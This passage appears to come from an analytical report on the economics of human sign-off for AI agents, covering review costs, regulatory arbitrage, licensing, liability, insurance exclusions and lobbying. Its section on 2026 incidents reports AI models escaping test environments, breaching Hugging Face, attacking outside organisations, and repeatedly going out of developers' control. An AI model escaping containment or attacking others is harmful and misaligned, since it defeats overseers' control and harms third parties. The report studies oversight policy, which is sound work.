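The duty stops companies from taking the cheapest option, which is to have no approval step. But as long as inspectors check only that a signature exists, the cheapest way to comply is to have someone click to approve without a review. The company then spends $500 a day on an approval step that benefits no one.

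The real review would be worthwhile if mistakes cost the company more. At the testers' average catch rate, a 30-second review becomes cheaper than a three-second one once each harmful action costs the company more than about $33,000. A law that let victims claim compensation could raise the cost to that level. Inspectors could also make the real review worthwhile by planting errors and penalising the company for missing them, since the click would then no longer count as compliance.

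The reverse happens when most of the harm falls on somebody else. If the company bears only a tenth of the $20,000, even perfect reviewers would save it only $2,000 a day and cost $5,000. The classifier would still be worth using, because it would save $1,780 and cost $300. Health insurers and employers that screen applicants are closer to this case.

A duty can also remove the competitive disadvantage. If every rival has to pay for the same approvals, each can pass the cost on to customers without losing them to the others. But this requires the duty to apply to every company that does the work.

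### Mortgage lending by non-banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, American mortgage lending moved quickly from banks to less tightly regulated competitors. Banks faced higher capital requirements, stricter supervision and lawsuits over old loans. Non-bank lenders, which take no deposits, avoided much of this, and their share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015.

Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru studied why non-banks grew in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018). They found that banks cut back more in places where they were more exposed to the new regulatory burdens, and non-banks partly filled the gap. Using a model of the mortgage market, they attributed roughly 60% of the non-banks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology. An earlier draft had put the shares at up to 55% and 35%, according to Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth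 in ‘Shadow Banking’*. The split therefore depends on modelling choices, but regulation had the larger share in both versions.

The online lenders among the non-banks attracted borrowers even though they charged about 0.15 percentage points more than other non-banks, or some $450 a year on a $300,000 loan. Borrowers seem to have paid for convenience. This suggests that a company could lose customers because of slow approvals even if the reviewers' wages hardly affected its prices.

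The comparison with sign-off is loose, because capital requirements cost far more than a signature and non-banks still had to obey consumer lending laws. The study shows that business can move to less regulated rivals within a few years, but not that an approval step alone would cause this. Online lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that support the market for standard mortgages. A government that provides such support could require approvals or logs in return, even from lenders that are not subject to banking rules.

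Banks lost business because the extra burdens applied to banks rather than to lending, so other companies could offer the same loans without them. The US rules on drug manufacturing apply to the product, so a software company that started making drugs would need a quality unit too. When a duty applies to an activity, customers can avoid companies that bear it only by using ones that break the law.

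### Companies run by agents

If approvals were a serious handicap, companies run almost entirely by agents should be winning customers, but there is little evidence so far on whether they are. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a San Francisco start-up whose network of agents runs three small digital businesses. By Skyfall's own figures, one business increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another's was 3% lower than at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. These figures don't measure profit, and without a comparison to similar businesses managed by people, it is unclear how much of the growth came from the agents.

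Skyfall, a company whose purpose is to show that agents can run a business, still has a human owner who sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. The agents also caused delays of their own. During a routine website update, two of them kept handing the same task back to each other because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access it needed. The system then changed its rules so that a third agent settles such disputes.

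Public reports suggest that regulated companies are becoming more cautious. Large banks have been restricting their agents, according to *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026). *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that US and European regulators are scrutinising banks' agents and their ability to recover from serious disruptions. These reports could miss banks that have quietly relaxed their approvals, since those banks would have no reason to announce it. Banks' announcements also don't show how much they have automated. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises scepticism about claims of AI adoption because the industry has no clear definition of adoption.

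### Lobbying over the duties

Companies can also escape a costly duty by persuading lawmakers to change it, as Kulveit and colleagues predict. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked the EU to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. The EU later delayed the Act's high-risk rules, but the letter's influence is uncertain because missing technical standards also gave lawmakers a reason to delay. The companies objected to the Act's complexity in general and did not single out human oversight.

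Lobbying can also protect oversight requirements. American audit firms oppose the SEC's plan to exempt more companies from audits of their controls, which the firms sell. A company that has already paid for reviewers and validated software also has a reason to want new rivals to bear the same costs. The forecast that financial interests will always work against oversight is therefore too simple, at least where companies profit from providing it. But these providers profit more from having the requirement in place than from how well it works, so they may accept a version that consists mostly of signatures.

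### Licences and liability

Licensing is most effective at stopping companies from competing by skipping review when they need the licence to operate and can lose it for doing so. Drug manufacturers are in much the same position, because regulators can ban their products. But a licence preserves only the approval steps it requires, so stockbrokers, who also need a licence, could still stop approving orders by hand.

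Liability applies to new and established companies, whether or not they need a licence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information that its website chatbot had given a passenger about refunds, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger received only about 800 Canadian dollars, which would not pay for much human review. Claims have to be large or numerous to change a company's decision to drop approvals, and victims have to know that the agent made a mistake.

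Companies can also try to shift liability to others. According to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026), regulators are reportedly examining whether banks allocate liability for AI agents unfairly. If a bank could make others pay for its agents' mistakes, it would have less reason to check the agents' work. Regulators who prevent this give banks more reason to check, without requiring any particular kind of check.

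### Insurers exclude AI losses

Insurance can weaken the effect of liability. If a policy pays 80% of each $20,000 loss in the model, the company bears $4,000, which is less than the $5,000 cost of a day's review. If the insurer excludes AI losses, the company bears the full $20,000.

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In August, Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it, and that many companies have lost cover without knowing it. Kenneally's new company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she benefits if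 they worry about it.

The trend is far from complete. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI and that the market has no clear standard. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

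Whether insurance exclusions encourage approvals depends on their wording. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage. One likely dispute concerns a loss from an action that an AI agent proposed and a person approved. If the exclusion covers any loss connected with AI, approval does not restore the company's cover, so the exclusion gives the company no reason to obtain it. If the exclusion covers only actions that no person approved, the company has a strong reason to obtain approval and keep proof of it. Even then, the exclusion encourages careful review only if the insurer also examines how the reviewer worked.

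Insurers may prefer software in any case. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor would pay for the mistakes its software misses, so it has a direct interest in catching as many as it can. The illustrative model's results also favour software.

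### Responses to the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Governments reacted within months, which supports Jedlička's point that people push back.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke unfair competition law, and it wants civil penalties and changes to OpenAI's business practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". His accusation is close to the competition argument, but he holds that OpenAI could have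 chosen differently and is responsible for its choice. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). The company says every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. If so, that would support the view that the pressure comes from the industry rather than one company's culture, though it would not excuse weak safeguards.

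Much of the complaint concerns records. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. The state also alleges that the company answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations, but they show what investigators ask for after an agent causes harm. Any company that uses agents might have to produce the same kind of record.

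Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and is preparing formal investigations. The investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies. The AI Act may not cover incidents during internal tests because it exempts research, and by October lawyers had disputed how far it applies, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

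Both responses target AI developers, whose agents escaped during tests. Neither requires a bank or retailer to have a person approve what its agents do. Isolation, monitoring and the ability to stop the agents would have suited these tests better than approving every action. The effect on business users is more likely to be indirect: their boards, insurers and regulators may demand tighter limits now that they have seen that agents can attack outsiders.

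### Which work each argument describes

The competition argument applies to work with many low-stakes actions, where customers notice delay and the company can reverse most mistakes. Software development and small web businesses like Skyfall's are good examples. Few of these companies need a licence, and new ones can start without approval steps.

Licences and liability work best where a single mistake is expensive and investigators can trace it to the company responsible, as with large bank transfers or the release of a drug. Review is also a small part of the price in such work. Two hours of a pharmacist's time adds almost nothing to the cost of a million tablets, so a rival that skipped the review would gain little and risk closure.

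Decisions to refuse insurance claims or reject job applicants fit neither description well. The law often requires a person to take part in them, but the company seldom faces consequences for careless review. Competition then pushes companies to spend less time on each case, because a quick sign-off costs less and is hard to tell from a careful one.

One company can also face both kinds of pressure. A bank might let an agent answer routine emails without approval, because customers leave if they have to wait, but still require two employees to approve every transfer above $50,000. Competition would then center on the transfer threshold. Each time a rival raised its threshold to $100,000 without suffering a loss, the bank's managers would find it harder to justify keeping theirs at $50,000.
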